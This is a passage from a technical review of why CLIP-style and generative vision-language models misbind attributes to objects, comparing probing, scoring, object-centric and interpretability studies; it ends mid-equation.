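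Their scenes used 8 colours and 8 shapes, which make 64 possible objects. For each image they picked 6 colours and 6 shapes at random, then placed 18 of the 36 possible combinations without overlap, using every chosen colour and shape at least once. The test images contained combinations of features that were absent from the probes' training data. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits, of which the features alone accounted for 7.0.

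They probed DINOv2-Large, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. The last column of the table gives the share of the remaining information after they subtracted what the representation reveals about the features.

| What the probe read | Type of probe | Bits recovered | Share of 39.9 bits | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
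| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A linear probe can only weight and add the entries of the vector, while a quadratic probe can also multiply them with each other. The deep network recovered little more than the quadratic probe despite having far more parameters, so Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the binding information in the summary token takes the form of products. Forcing the probes for "red square" and "red circle" to share their weights for "red" reduced the recovered information by only 2.4 bits. This suggests a structured code built from colour and shape, like the matrix of products in the first section, rather than an unrelated pattern for every object.

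The patch tokens contain nearly all the binding information and the summary token loses about half of it, which is the strongest evidence that compression loses this information. But scenes with 18 objects are crowded, and 19.4 bits is far more than the one bit needed to tell a red square and a blue circle from the reverse. Limited capacity can explain errors in crowded scenes much more easily than errors with two objects.

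Vector length also doesn't seem to set the limit. With 7 colours and 7 shapes, Huang and colleagues probed CLIP's summary token together with the average of its patch tokens. When the same architecture received images of 336 pixels a side instead of 224, the share of binding information beyond features rose from 47.7% to 56.4%, although the vectors had the same number of entries.

The linear row matters most for dual encoders. For a given caption, CLIP's score is a weighted sum of the image vector's entries, so it is a linear reading. If the pairings are encoded in products of those entries, the score can't read them directly. However, DINOv2 was not trained to match captions, and the linear probes of Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh did find binding information in CLIP. Huang and colleagues also caution that a probe shows what could be read from a representation, not whether the model uses it.

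### Comparing words with patches

If the information is in the patch tokens, the obvious remedy is to use them for scoring. Kang and colleagues left CLIP's encoders unchanged and computed the cosine between every word token of the caption and every patch token of the image. This gives a map of 30 rows and 197 columns, with words and patches kept in order. A small convolutional network, which detects local patterns in a grid, turns the map into a score. Words such as "above" or "not" have no patch of their own, so they replaced those words' rows with fixed random patterns that the network can learn to recognise.

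The network was trained on about 20,000 examples, each with a correct pair and a near miss. The table gives its accuracy in per cent when trained on COCO photographs.

| Test | Chance | CLIP B/16 | NegCLIP | Word-patch maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, rendered shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| Binding, Natural Colors composites | 50.0 | 63.1 | 79.2 | 95.7 |
| Binding, ARO attribution | 50.0 | 61.8 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
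| Position, What's Up | 25.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 63.7 |
| Negation, NegBench on COCO | 25.0 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 48.6 |

The gain on position is the most convincing, because Kang and colleagues ran controls for it. Fine-tuning CLIP on their synthetic training data left its What's Up score at 25.5%, and training a new scorer on CLIP's two final vectors left it at 25.4%. The maps reached 62.6% with the same data. Kang and colleagues ran no such controls for the binding tests, where the near misses in training could account for part of the gain. On CLEVR-bind the maps still got 60% of the items wrong. On SugarCrepe's swapped objects they scored 59.8%, no better than CLIP's 60.2%. They reached 63.8% after a language model simplified the captions and the network was trained on swapped nouns.

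The network also got worse at plain recognition. Kang and colleagues call the drop minimal, but accuracy on a standard set of flower species fell from 67.7% to 43.7%.

### Attention between image and text during training

MACCO, one of the versions of CLIP with extra training in composition described above, tries to get the benefit of token-level comparison while keeping the single vector. Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, hide the attribute and relation words of a caption and train the model to fill them in from the picture. They also hide the matching image regions and train the model to restore them from the caption. The model does both through cross-attention, in which each hidden token takes a weighted average over the tokens of the other input. After training, the researchers discard the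 cross-attention layers and use the encoders like an ordinary CLIP.

MACCO raised the score on ARO's word-order test from 54.1% to 76.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs lowered it to 49.1%. Scores on attributes improved much less. On ARO attribution, MACCO scored 68.5%, ordinary fine-tuning 66.2% and the original CLIP 62.7%. On SugarCrepe's attribute items, they scored 79.1%, 77.7% and 70.8% respectively. So most of the improvement on attributes came from training further on good captions.

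### One slot for each object

Assouel, Bordes and colleagues (2025) went further in *Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*. Their model, OC-CLIP, replaces the single image vector with a set of slots, vectors that each represent one object. A language model parses the caption, so "a red apple to the left of a blue car" becomes two objects, "red apple" and "blue car", and one relation between them. The text encoder then turns each object phrase into its own vector.

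Each phrase searches the patch tokens for its object. In ordinary attention, the weights of one query add up to one over all patches. In OC-CLIP, the weights of one patch add up to one over all queries, so the phrases compete for it, and a patch that goes mostly to "red apple" contributes little to "blue car". Extra default queries absorb the patches that the caption doesn't mention. The slot *S*<sub>i</sub> for phrase *i* collects the content of the patches it won, and the score for image *x* and parsed caption *G* is

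$$
S(x, G) = \frac{\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{M} \cos(N_i, S_i) + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{P} f(r_j, S_{s_j}, S_{o_j})}{\alpha M + \beta P}
$$

*N*<sub>i</sub> is the vector of phrase *i*, *M* is the number of objects, and *P* is the number of relations. The function *f* measures how well relation *r*<sub>j</sub> fits the slots of its subject and object. The weights *α* and *β* are learned. The training loss combines a contrastive loss, as in CLIP, with a term that penalises the model for failing to distinguish a relation from the same relation with its subject and object swapped. The swapped relation is a kind of hard negative, but the loss includes such negatives only for relations.

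Assouel and colleagues first trained OC-CLIP on rendered pairs of animals with different textures, such as a red elephant and a white fish, and tested whether it could reject the caption with the textures swapped. After training on 70% of the possible pairs, with no swapped examples, it scored 98% on pairs of animals it had not seen together. CLIP scored 66% when fine-tuned on the same images, and 88% when its training also included swapped versions of 70% of the pairs.

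For photographs, they trained on COCO and two related collections. The table gives accuracy on SugarCrepe in per cent, where chance is 50%.

| | Swapped attributes | Swapped objects | Replaced object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned on the same data | 72.4 | 63.1 | 95.4 |
| NegCLIP | 75.4 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| OC-CLIP with CLIP's image encoder | 87.5 | 76.6 | 94.6 |
| OC-CLIP with DINOv2 as image encoder | 88.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 |

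OC-CLIP's gains are on the swap tests, where binding matters, and its scores on replaced objects hardly change. The version with DINOv2 did best, which fits the finding that DINOv2's patch tokens preserve the pairings of objects and attributes. The comparison isn't quite even, because OC-CLIP trained for 100 passes through the data and the fine-tuned CLIP for 20.

It is less clear that the slots produce the improvement. When Assouel and colleagues replaced the competition between phrases with ordinary cross-attention, accuracy on attributes fell only from 89.0% to 85.9%. Much of the gain may come from the parser, which gives the model "red apple" as a single unit, so the text side no longer has to bind anything. The parser can also fail. One alternative they tried merged "a woman in blue and a woman in red" into a single woman in "blue red clothes". With a simple grammar-based parser, accuracy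 on swapped objects dropped by 9.3 points. According to *Lost in the Slots* (2026), work of this kind has yet to establish whether existing object-centric designs are enough to fix binding failures.

OC-CLIP also beat CLIP by 12.7 points on swapped attributes when trained from scratch on 15 million web images. But it scored 45.0% on ImageNet, where binding hardly matters, against CLIP's 32.2%, so part of its advantage comes from learning faster from the same captions.

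### The price of giving up the single vector

Dual encoders compress each image into one vector to make large collections practical to search. A photo library can run every picture through CLIP once and store the vectors. A search then encodes only the caption and looks for the nearest stored vectors, which existing software does quickly even for billions of images.

OC-CLIP doesn't allow this arrangement because its slots depend on the caption. The library can store the patch tokens, but for each new caption the model has to attend to the patches of every picture before it can score them. Kang and colleagues' maps have the same drawback, since each image-text pair needs up to 30 × 197 = 5,910 cosines and a pass through the network, where CLIP needs one cosine. Training also takes more computation, because a contrastive batch compares every image with every caption. Assouel and colleagues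 put the total computation at 2.2 times CLIP's with a base-sized image encoder and 1.3 times with a large one, where the encoder accounts for most of the computation.

A search engine can compromise by using CLIP's stored vectors to draw up a shortlist and the slower method to reorder it. This suits what Diwan and colleagues found on Winoground, where CLIP often identified the right pair of pictures but failed to choose between them. But the slower method can't recover a picture that the shortlist missed.

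## The view that the two encoders combine concepts differently

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh argue that in simple scenes CLIP's image vector and text vector each contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. The two vectors encode these pairings in different forms, so the pairings have no reliable effect on the score when CLIP compares the vectors. If they are right, CLIP needs a better way of comparing its vectors rather than longer vectors or new encoders. Scoring a caption against patch tokens or slots is worth the extra computation only if the single vectors have lost the pairings.

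They used three datasets of rendered two-object scenes. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals, but colour reveals position because a blue animal is always on the left and a red one on the right. They therefore made PUG:SPARE, in which any of eight colours can occur on either side. When CLIP chose between a scene's caption and the same caption with the colours swapped, it was right 50% to 58% of the time on test scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

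### Reading colours from one vector

Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear probes on the vectors of one encoder at a time, leaving the encoder unchanged. Each kind of object had its own probe. The cube probe, for example, had to predict the cube's colour from the vector of a scene containing a cube. The test scenes combined objects that had not appeared together in training, such as a brown cube and a red cylinder, although training did include brown cubes with other objects.

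The probes gave the right colour for 95% to 99% of test scenes using the image vectors of CLIP L/14, a large version of CLIP. They were right for 99% to 100% using its text vectors, and for 90% to 98% using the image vectors of two smaller versions.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these figures with a random guess among eight colours, which is right 12.5% of the time. A fairer baseline is the accuracy possible from a vector that encodes which colours are present but not which object has which. In CLEVR the two objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight, so guessing between the colours present would be right in 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56% of scenes. The probes did far better than that too.

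As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to report which colours were present. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The 85% is surprisingly high for an encoder whose training didn't require it to record pairings. In a later paper by the same three researchers, Uselis and colleagues ran a similar control with encoders whose weights were still random. On PUG:SPARE, linear probes ranked both objects in the scene above every absent one for 71% of pictures, compared with 96% for the trained CLIP. A successful probe therefore shows that the encoder has preserved the pairings, but not that training taught it to represent them.

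When Koishigarina and colleagues raised the number of objects in CLEVR scenes from two to ten, the probe's accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% to about 60%, while its accuracy on text vectors stayed above 80%. Part of the fall comes from a stricter test, because if a scene held several cubes, the probe had to get all their colours right. The researchers suggest that captions are easier because each object has its own words, while an image encoder has to separate objects from a shared array of pixels.

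They also borrowed a search task that Campbell and colleagues had designed for generative models. The task is to tell whether a picture of many green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors answered correctly more than 80% of the time in pictures with up to 35 objects. CLIP itself did no better than chance at choosing between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that didn't.

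This test is weaker evidence of binding than the colour probes, because a model could pass it by counting features accurately. The picture has exactly as many red things as cubes unless it contains a red sphere, which adds one more red thing. A linear classifier could compute that difference from a sum of features, without any information about how they are paired. Counting to within one object among 35 is a lot to expect of CLIP, so binding may still be the likelier explanation.

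### A matrix between the two encoders

The success of linear probes matters because CLIP's score is also linear in the image vector. Let *v* be the image vector of a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, and let *w*<sub>cube,red</sub> be the weights by which the cube probe scores the answer "red". If both probes are right, then, leaving out constant terms,

$$
w_{\text{cube,red}} \cdot v > w_{\text{cube,blue}} \cdot v, \qquad w_{\text{sphere,blue}} \cdot v > w_{\text{sphere,red}} \cdot v
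$$

and adding the two gives

$$
(w_{\text{cube,red}} + w_{\text{sphere,blue}}) \cdot v \;>\; (w_{\text{cube,blue}} + w_{\text{sphere,red}}) \cdot v
$$

So a text encoder that turned "red cube and blue sphere" into the first sum and the swapped caption into the second would match this picture correctly. CLIP's text encoder doesn't produce those vectors, even though the image vectors allow a correct match.

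Koishigarina and colleagues tried to repair this with a single matrix *A*. They kept both encoders fixed and replaced the score *v* · *t*, where *t* is the text vector, with *v* · (*At*). The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves the score unchanged. They then trained it with CLIP's contrastive loss, adding captions with swapped attributes to each batch. For CLIP L/14, the matrix has about 590,000 entries, while the whole model has 428 million parameters.

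The results below are percentages on test scenes. In the first test, the model chooses between the right caption and the swapped one, and in the second, it chooses from all captions in the set. "Fine-tuned" means that training changed both encoders.

| | CLIP | With the matrix | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or swapped, CLEVR | 58 | 95 | 100 |
| Right or swapped, PUG:SPAR | 53 | 97 | 100 |
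| Right or swapped, PUG:SPARE | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| All captions, CLEVR | 36 | 93 | 97 |
| All captions, PUG:SPAR | 9 | 91 | 99 |
| All captions, PUG:SPARE | 6 | 90 | 100 |

A matrix applied to the captions can't add anything to the image vectors, so those vectors must already have contained the pairings of attributes with objects, in a form that a weighted sum can use. This is the best evidence that the two encoders combine concepts differently, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that CLIP loses these pairings when it compresses a picture of two objects.

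The matrix did almost as well without swapped captions in the batches, scoring 95%, 97% and 90% on the three sets, probably because the sets are so small. CLEVR has only 192 different scenes by colour and shape, so an ordinary batch already contains scenes that nearly match.

The gains were smaller on photographs. A matrix trained on COCO raised CLIP B/32's accuracy from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. NegCLIP, with all 151 million parameters retrained, scored 71% and 75%. Here the swapped captions in training did matter for attributes, since the matrix scored 64% on ARO without them.

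Part of these gains may have nothing to do with binding. The wrong captions for COCO came from shuffling nouns and adjectives, which produces phrases such as "a red moped on a helmet man". As with ARO's false captions, a model can tell that these are wrong from the wording alone, which isn't possible for the rendered scenes.

The matrix lowered accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by category name from 56% to 46% when trained on COCO, and to 51% when trained on a larger web collection. The score on What's Up, which tests positions, stayed at 31% until Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on captions with wrong positions, and then rose to 54%.

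To check directly whether the encoders represent pairings differently, they compared the weights of probes trained on image vectors with those of probes trained on text vectors. The cosines between the weights were 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three sets. Applying the matrix raised them to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65.

The low starting values are weaker evidence than they seem. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into many features with only a few active at once, to find matching features in CLIP's two encoders. One image feature and one text feature both respond to baseball and tend to be active together (correlation 0.67), yet the cosine distance between their directions is 0.42, where 0 would mean the same direction. CLIP matches pictures of baseball to the word easily, so some difference in direction is normal and harmless. The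 probe directions for pairings do seem to differ more, but the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

### Scenes as sums of object vectors

In their later paper, Uselis and colleagues asked what form the pairings take inside each encoder. They describe a scene *s* as a list of objects and each object as a list of concept values, such as (red, cube). The binding function of an encoder is the rule that turns this list into a vector:

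$$
B_{\text{img}}(s) = f(x_s), \qquad B_{\text{txt}}(s) = q(y_s)
$$

Here *x*<sub>s</sub> is a picture of the scene, *y*<sub>s</sub> is its caption, and *f* and *q* are the two encoders. CLIP matches pictures and captions correctly if *f* and *q* give compatible vectors for the same scene, including scenes with combinations that were not in its training data.

Their first finding is that a two-object vector is close to the sum of two object vectors. They estimated the vector *u*<sub>o</sub> of an object *o* by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain it, then measured how well the sums reproduce the real scene vectors:

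$$
R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_s \lVert f(x_s) - u_{o_1} - u_{o_2} \rVert^2}{\sum_s \lVert f(x_s) - \bar f \rVert^2}
$$

*f̄* is the average of all scene vectors. An *R*² of 1 means that the sums are exact, and 0 means that they do no better than predicting *f̄* every time. For CLIP's text vectors, *R*² was 0.90, or 0.92 with a separate average for each of the two places an object can take in a scene. The corresponding values for pictures from PUG:SPARE were 0.75 and 0.84. An encoder with random weights gave 0.47 and 0.69 for text, and 0.47 and 0.53 for pictures.

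Like the six-entry code in the previous section, a sum of object vectors distinguishes a scene from its swapped version unless every object vector is just the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. For text, the object vectors are nearly such sums. Sums of concept vectors alone reach an *R*² of 0.83, so the pairings account for only about seven percentage points of the variation.

This suggests why the scores come out near chance. Write the right caption's vector as *c* + *b* and the swapped caption's as *c* + *b*′, where *c* is the sum of the concept vectors, which both captions share, and *b* and *b*′ are the remainders. Apart from small differences in length, the difference between the two scores for an image vector *v* is

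$$
v \cdot (c + b) - v \cdot (c + b') = v \cdot (b - b')
$$

When two captions contain the same concepts, those concepts contribute equally to both similarity scores and cancel. The model's choice then depends entirely on the small remainders, the parts of the text vectors left after the shared concepts are removed. If these remainders point in directions unrelated to those that record the pairings of objects and attributes in the image vector, the choice is effectively random.

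For images, the split between concepts and pairings depends on the averaging method. With plain averages, concepts alone give an *R*² of 0.30 and objects give 0.75. With separate averages for each position, the figures are 0.71 and 0.84. Uselis and colleagues conclude from the second pair that concepts explain most of the variation. But a vector for "red in the first position" ties a colour to a position. Combined with a vector for "cube in the first position", it identifies a red cube, so the 0.71 includes some binding.

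### Editing a scene and taking it apart

If a scene vector is a sum, it should be possible to exchange one object by arithmetic. Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vector of one object and added that of another:

$$
\tilde z = f(x_s) - u_{o_1} + u_{o_1'}
$$

To turn a red cube into a green one, for instance, they subtracted the "red cube" vector and added the "green cube" vector, then looked for the real scene whose vector was nearest to the result. This was the intended scene every time on CLEVR, 94% of the time on PUG:SPARE, and 99% of the time on captions. Object vectors taken from pictures of a single object also worked 97% of the time on CLEVR. On 625 generated pictures of everyday things with patterned surfaces, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase, the method found the intended picture 68% of the time, where chance is 0.16%.

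These figures are for scenes whose two objects have no colour or shape in common. When the objects shared a colour or shape, success dropped to 39% on CLEVR and 73% on captions. Uselis and colleagues suspect that the contributions of similar objects overlap, so subtracting one disturbs the other.

Arithmetic in the text space can also correct some retrieval errors. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) corrects misassigned attributes by shifting the affected object's vector along a direction for the attribute. This method didn't work for shape, which accounted for 94 of the 408 misassigned attributes, because the shape is part of the noun and has no direction of its own. Misassigned attributes were a minor problem in that test, since 9,644 of the 10,000 pictures that CLIP retrieved did not match the structure of the requested scene at all.

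Next, Uselis and colleagues tested which part of a scene vector the probes rely on. They subtracted either the scene's concept vectors or its object vectors, then trained new linear probes on what was left. The table shows how often, in per cent, the probes recognised the concepts and the objects in PUG:SPARE scenes and their captions.

| | Text: concepts | Text: objects | Image: concepts | Image: objects |
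|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 100 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| Concept vectors removed | 6 | 99 | 5 | 85 |
| Object vectors removed | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Vectors of randomly assigned objects removed | 96 | 100 | 86 | 92 |

After the concept vectors are removed, a probe can no longer detect whether the scene contains something red, but it can still detect whether it contains a red cube. The remaining parts of "red cube" and "red sphere" evidently share no direction for red. Removing the object vectors eliminates both kinds of information, because the object vectors include the concepts.

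The collapses in the table are nearly automatic, because a linear probe relies mainly on differences between group averages, and subtracting the averages removes them. An encoder with random weights shows the same collapses. The results for objects after the concepts are removed (99% and 85%) are more informative, because they show that each encoder has a separate signal for the combination. In the terms of the first section, CLIP's vectors contain a large compositional code and a small conjunctive one.

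### A rule that is hard to predict

A conjunctive code can follow a simple rule, such as multiplying a colour vector by a shape vector. Anyone who knows the vectors for "blue" and "sphere" can then work out the one for "blue sphere". The code can also resemble a lookup table with an unrelated entry for every combination, in which case the entry for "blue sphere" can't be worked out from the others.

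To see which of these CLIP resembles, Uselis and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of each object's colour and shape. The training scenes covered between 10% and 90% of the possible objects, and the test scenes contained only the others. They then applied probes trained on the real vectors to the predicted ones.

The probes recognised the concepts in the predicted image vectors in up to 97% of cases, but both objects in no more than 17%. Accuracy on objects stayed below 20% for CLIP's image vectors, regardless of network size or the share of objects in training. The best accuracy for text vectors was 21%. Two other kinds of predictor, built from decision trees, did even worse, as did a formula that multiplies concept vectors. Uselis and colleagues therefore call CLIP's binding function complex, and in a plain-language summary they describe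 CLIP as essentially memorising each combination separately.

If the two encoders combine concepts differently, they would not produce matching vectors for new combinations. Suppose training includes pictures and captions of red cubes, red spheres and blue cubes, but no blue spheres. The contrastive loss brings the image and text vectors together for those three. If both encoders multiply colour by shape, their match on "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" carries over to blue spheres. If each encoder instead has its own table with a separate vector for every combination, the entries for blue spheres can be anything, and nothing makes them match. In general, fewer simple rules than complicated ones fit the same training data, so two encoders that both learn simple rules are more likely to learn the same one.

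The matrix's results fit this account. In the scenes described above, every combination of one colour and one shape occurred in training. Koishigarina and colleagues also tried an older version of CLEVR that leaves some combinations, such as brown cubes, out of training. There the matrix scored 1.29%, against 94.3% when they split the same data so that every combination occurred in training. In their example of this older kind of test, the model chooses among five captions. If every question has five, guessing would score 20%, so the matrix must have favoured combinations it had seen. Fine-tuning CLIP's own encoders did no better, at 0.25%. So a matrix can align the entries it has seen without aligning the rest.

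These results call for caution because "complex" here means hard to predict for the three kinds of predictor that Uselis and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that this notion is relative to the predictor. An absolute measure, the length of the shortest possible description of a function, cannot be computed. The predictors also had few examples to learn from, since CLEVR has 24 different objects and PUG:SPARE has 96, and they might need more to learn even a fairly simple rule. However, the same kind of network did predict the vectors of small models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch and that bind well.

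A complex binding function also doesn't fully explain the failures by itself. CLIP fails on swaps of common colours and common shapes, many of which must have occurred somewhere in its 400 million training pairs. Even encoders that memorised each combination separately could have learned matching codes for those. To explain why CLIP's encoders didn't, Koishigarina and colleagues fall back on the argument that training hardly ever rewards binding, so nothing pushed the two encoders to represent combinations in the same way. The weak training signal would then be the cause of the mismatched codes.

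### Two objects and eighteen

The remaining dispute is over whether compression loses the pairings. Huang and colleagues recovered 48.5% of the information about objects from the summary token and 92.2% from the patch tokens. They criticise earlier studies of CLIP for relying on linear probes, which may miss information that is there because separating all possible combinations linearly can take a very large number of dimensions. This objection would be strong if Koishigarina and colleagues had found nothing, but they found the pairings with a linear probe. Their positive result is more convincing because this is the weakest kind of probe.

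The two sets of results can both be right because they concern very different scenes. Huang and colleagues obtained those percentages from DINOv2, which has no text encoder, on pictures with 18 objects. Uselis and colleagues also probed a smaller DINOv2, on pictures with two objects. Their linear probes recognised both objects in 92% of CLEVR scenes, while those of Huang and colleagues recovered only 0.8% of the binding information beyond features. Huang and colleagues also recovered a smaller share from CLIP as they increased the numbers of colours and shapes from one to seven each.

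The linear probe's failure at 18 objects suggests that the sum of object vectors breaks down in crowded pictures. If the sum were exact, and the 64 possible objects had vectors pointing in independent directions, a probe could recognise 18 objects as easily as two. The *R*² for CLIP on CLEVR was 0.78 or 0.83 with two objects, depending on the averaging, and 0.72 with three. Uselis and colleagues did not measure it for more than three.

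Other evidence suggests that compression isn't the whole problem. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) compares the words of a caption with the patch tokens, which preserve the pairings of objects and attributes, and reports that attribute words still often match patches of the wrong object. To address this, it shifts each object's text vector towards its own attribute and away from the others before the comparison. Lo measured the text encoders of 18 models in use and found that they separate a caption from its swapped version by only about 25% to 35% of the distance that staying close to a neutral paraphrase allows. Lo therefore attributes the problem to the code and the training objective.

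Testing a single version of CLIP on scenes of 2, 4, 8 and 18 objects, drawn with a fixed set of colours and shapes, would separate the two explanations. For each number of objects, the experiment would measure how much linear and more powerful probes recover from the image vector and from the text vector. It would also measure how often CLIP's score picks the right caption over one with two attributes swapped, before and after training a new matrix for scenes of that size. Training should include every combination of one colour and one shape, so that failures on new combinations don't confuse the result.

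If mismatched codes are the main cause, the probes and the matrix will stay accurate in scenes where CLIP's score is at chance, as they do with two objects. If compression is the main cause, both will fail as scenes gain more objects. Image probes fall to about 60% accuracy with ten objects, which suggests a gradual change from the first pattern to the second. But Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix only on rendered scenes with two objects, and Huang and colleagues tested no captions, so no one has yet measured the two causes on the same pictures.

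## The view that shared features interfere when objects are processed together

Generative models attend to the patch tokens directly and have no separate text encoder whose code could fail to match the image's, yet they also make binding errors, especially in crowded pictures. One explanation, from research on human vision, is that a network that represents every object with the same set of features can't fully separate objects it processes all at once, and that the errors are worst when objects share features.

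### Illusory conjunctions and visual search

Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed feature integration theory in 1980. As Wick (2026) summarises it in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, people register simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole visual field at once, but must attend to one place at a time to combine them into objects. When attention is overloaded or people must answer very quickly, they can assign a feature to the wrong object. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt called these errors illusory conjunctions in 1982. For example, someone who has seen a green square and a red circle may report a red square.

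Much of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. People find a red T among black Ts about equally fast however many black Ts there are. A red T among red Ls and black Ts shares its colour with the Ls and its shape with the other Ts, so people must look for the combination, and each extra item slows the search. In published data that Wick reanalysed, an extra item added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. The theory predicts such a difference because a person who checks items one by one can stop on finding the target but must check every item to be sure it is absent.

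Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Like Attention?* that the same times could come from a process that handles all items in parallel but with limited capacity, since it could also slow down as a display fills up. The evidence that matters most for binding comes from rapid judgements. When experimenters force people to answer too quickly to check items in turn, accuracy on conjunction searches drops rapidly as items are added.

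### Why anyone would reuse features

Steven Frankland and colleagues argued in 2021, as Campbell and colleagues recount it, that a system can handle only a few objects at a time because the shared features that help it generalise also make objects interfere with each other. It can avoid the interference by handling objects one after another, which takes longer, or by giving each combination its own units, which sacrifices generalisation.

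Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors in vision-language models show that the models have compositional codes, because a purely conjunctive code would cause no interference. This follows only if interference causes the errors. The explanation of CLIP's mismatched codes implies that two encoders would also fail on swaps if each memorised every combination in its own way.

The argument also needs an extra step to apply to a transformer. In the first section's toy sum, all the objects shared one vector. In a generative model, the patch tokens for a red square and a red circle can both contain the feature "red" without confusion, because they are different tokens. Interference can arise only where the network combines information from several tokens, as attention does.

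### Searching, counting and describing

Campbell and colleagues applied these ideas to four generative models in 2024: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models have since replaced all four. In the easy search, the model had to detect a green circle among red circles. In the conjunction search, it had to detect a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Each display had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of the displays contained the target. A second set of displays used the rendered spheres and cubes on which Koishigarina and colleagues later tested CLIP.

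All four models were perfect on the easy search, regardless of the number of distractors. On the conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone therefore can't explain the errors. But the conjunction search also required the models to tell small Ls from small Ts, while the easy search asked only whether anything green was present.

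The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect because the models were prompted to describe each shape before answering, so they could work through the display in writing.

Campbell and colleagues had the models count between 1 and 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to about five and dropped sharply from six, which is close to the number people can count at a glance. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. This fits the idea that similar objects interfere, but it isn't evidence of binding errors between colour and shape, because a picture of ten identical red squares has only one colour and one shape to pair. The difficulty there must lie in separating the objects from one another.

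The description task measured interference more directly. Campbell and colleagues defined a feature triplet as three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because the first two are green and the last two are triangles. If the model mixes up the features, it may report a yellow X.

When no two objects are identical, the number of triplets in a scene is

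$$
T = \sum_i \,(n_{\text{colour}}(i) - 1)\,(n_{\text{shape}}(i) - 1)
$$

where *n*<sub>colour</sub>(*i*) is the number of objects with the same colour as object *i*, counting itself, and *n*<sub>shape</sub>(*i*) is the same for its shape. Nine objects that each have their own colour and shape form no triplets. Nine objects made by combining three colours with three shapes form 9 × 2 × 2 = 36, since each object shares its colour with two others and its shape with two others.

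The models described scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 rendered objects as a structured list. Campbell and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn each list into the correct one. Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects. The same happened when four image generators, including DALL-E 3, drew scenes from written descriptions.

This is a correlation, and the error count combines omissions, wrong colours and misbindings, so it can't show that the additional errors were the illusory conjunctions the theory predicts. Scenes with many triplets also have few different colours and shapes, which makes their objects harder to tell apart whatever the task.

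A red square beside a blue circle forms no triplet, so the triplet count does not predict difficulty on two-object swaps, even though dual encoders often score near chance on them. In this form, the view applies mainly to crowded scenes.

### Position signals in Qwen2-VL-7B

Researchers need a generative model's internal vectors to find out how it keeps objects apart, but the companies behind the four models do not provide them. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, therefore studied the open model Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it several coloured shapes and an unfinished caption that mentioned all but one of them, such as "This is an image with an orange triangle and a". The model had to name the remaining object.

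Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token's current state. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to determine how much to attend to each of them, then collects information from them by averaging their values with those weights.

Assouel and colleagues found that the model works in stages. While it processes the words for an object already in the caption, heads in layers 15 to 17 attend to that object's image patches and retrieve its position. At the end of the caption, heads mainly in layers 18 to 21 compute the position of the next object to describe. Heads mainly in layers 21 to 27 then attend to the patches at that position and retrieve the object's colour and shape. At the last word of the caption, the model's internal vectors encode the next object's position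 first and its colour and shape a few layers later.

To test whether these heads perform this function, the researchers used causal patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose an orange triangle is on the left and a purple one on the right, and the orange one is already in the caption, so the correct answer is "purple". In a second picture, the triangles are swapped, so the purple one is on the left. If a head computes the position of the object not yet in the caption, copying its output from the second run into the first should direct the model to the left and change its answer to "orange".

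The score for each head measures this change:

$$
s = \big(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\big) - \big(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\big)
$$

*M*(*c*)[*a*] is the model's score for answer *a* in the ordinary run *c*, and *c*\* is the same run after patching. Here *a* is "purple" and *a*\* is "orange". If patching changes the scores from 5 for purple and 1 for orange to 2 and 4, then *s* = (4 − 2) − (1 − 5) = 6. A head with no influence has *s* = 0.

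They then edited the position signals on the patches themselves. For two positions A and B, they calculated the average difference between the keys of objects at B and at A, and used it to exchange the signals:

$$
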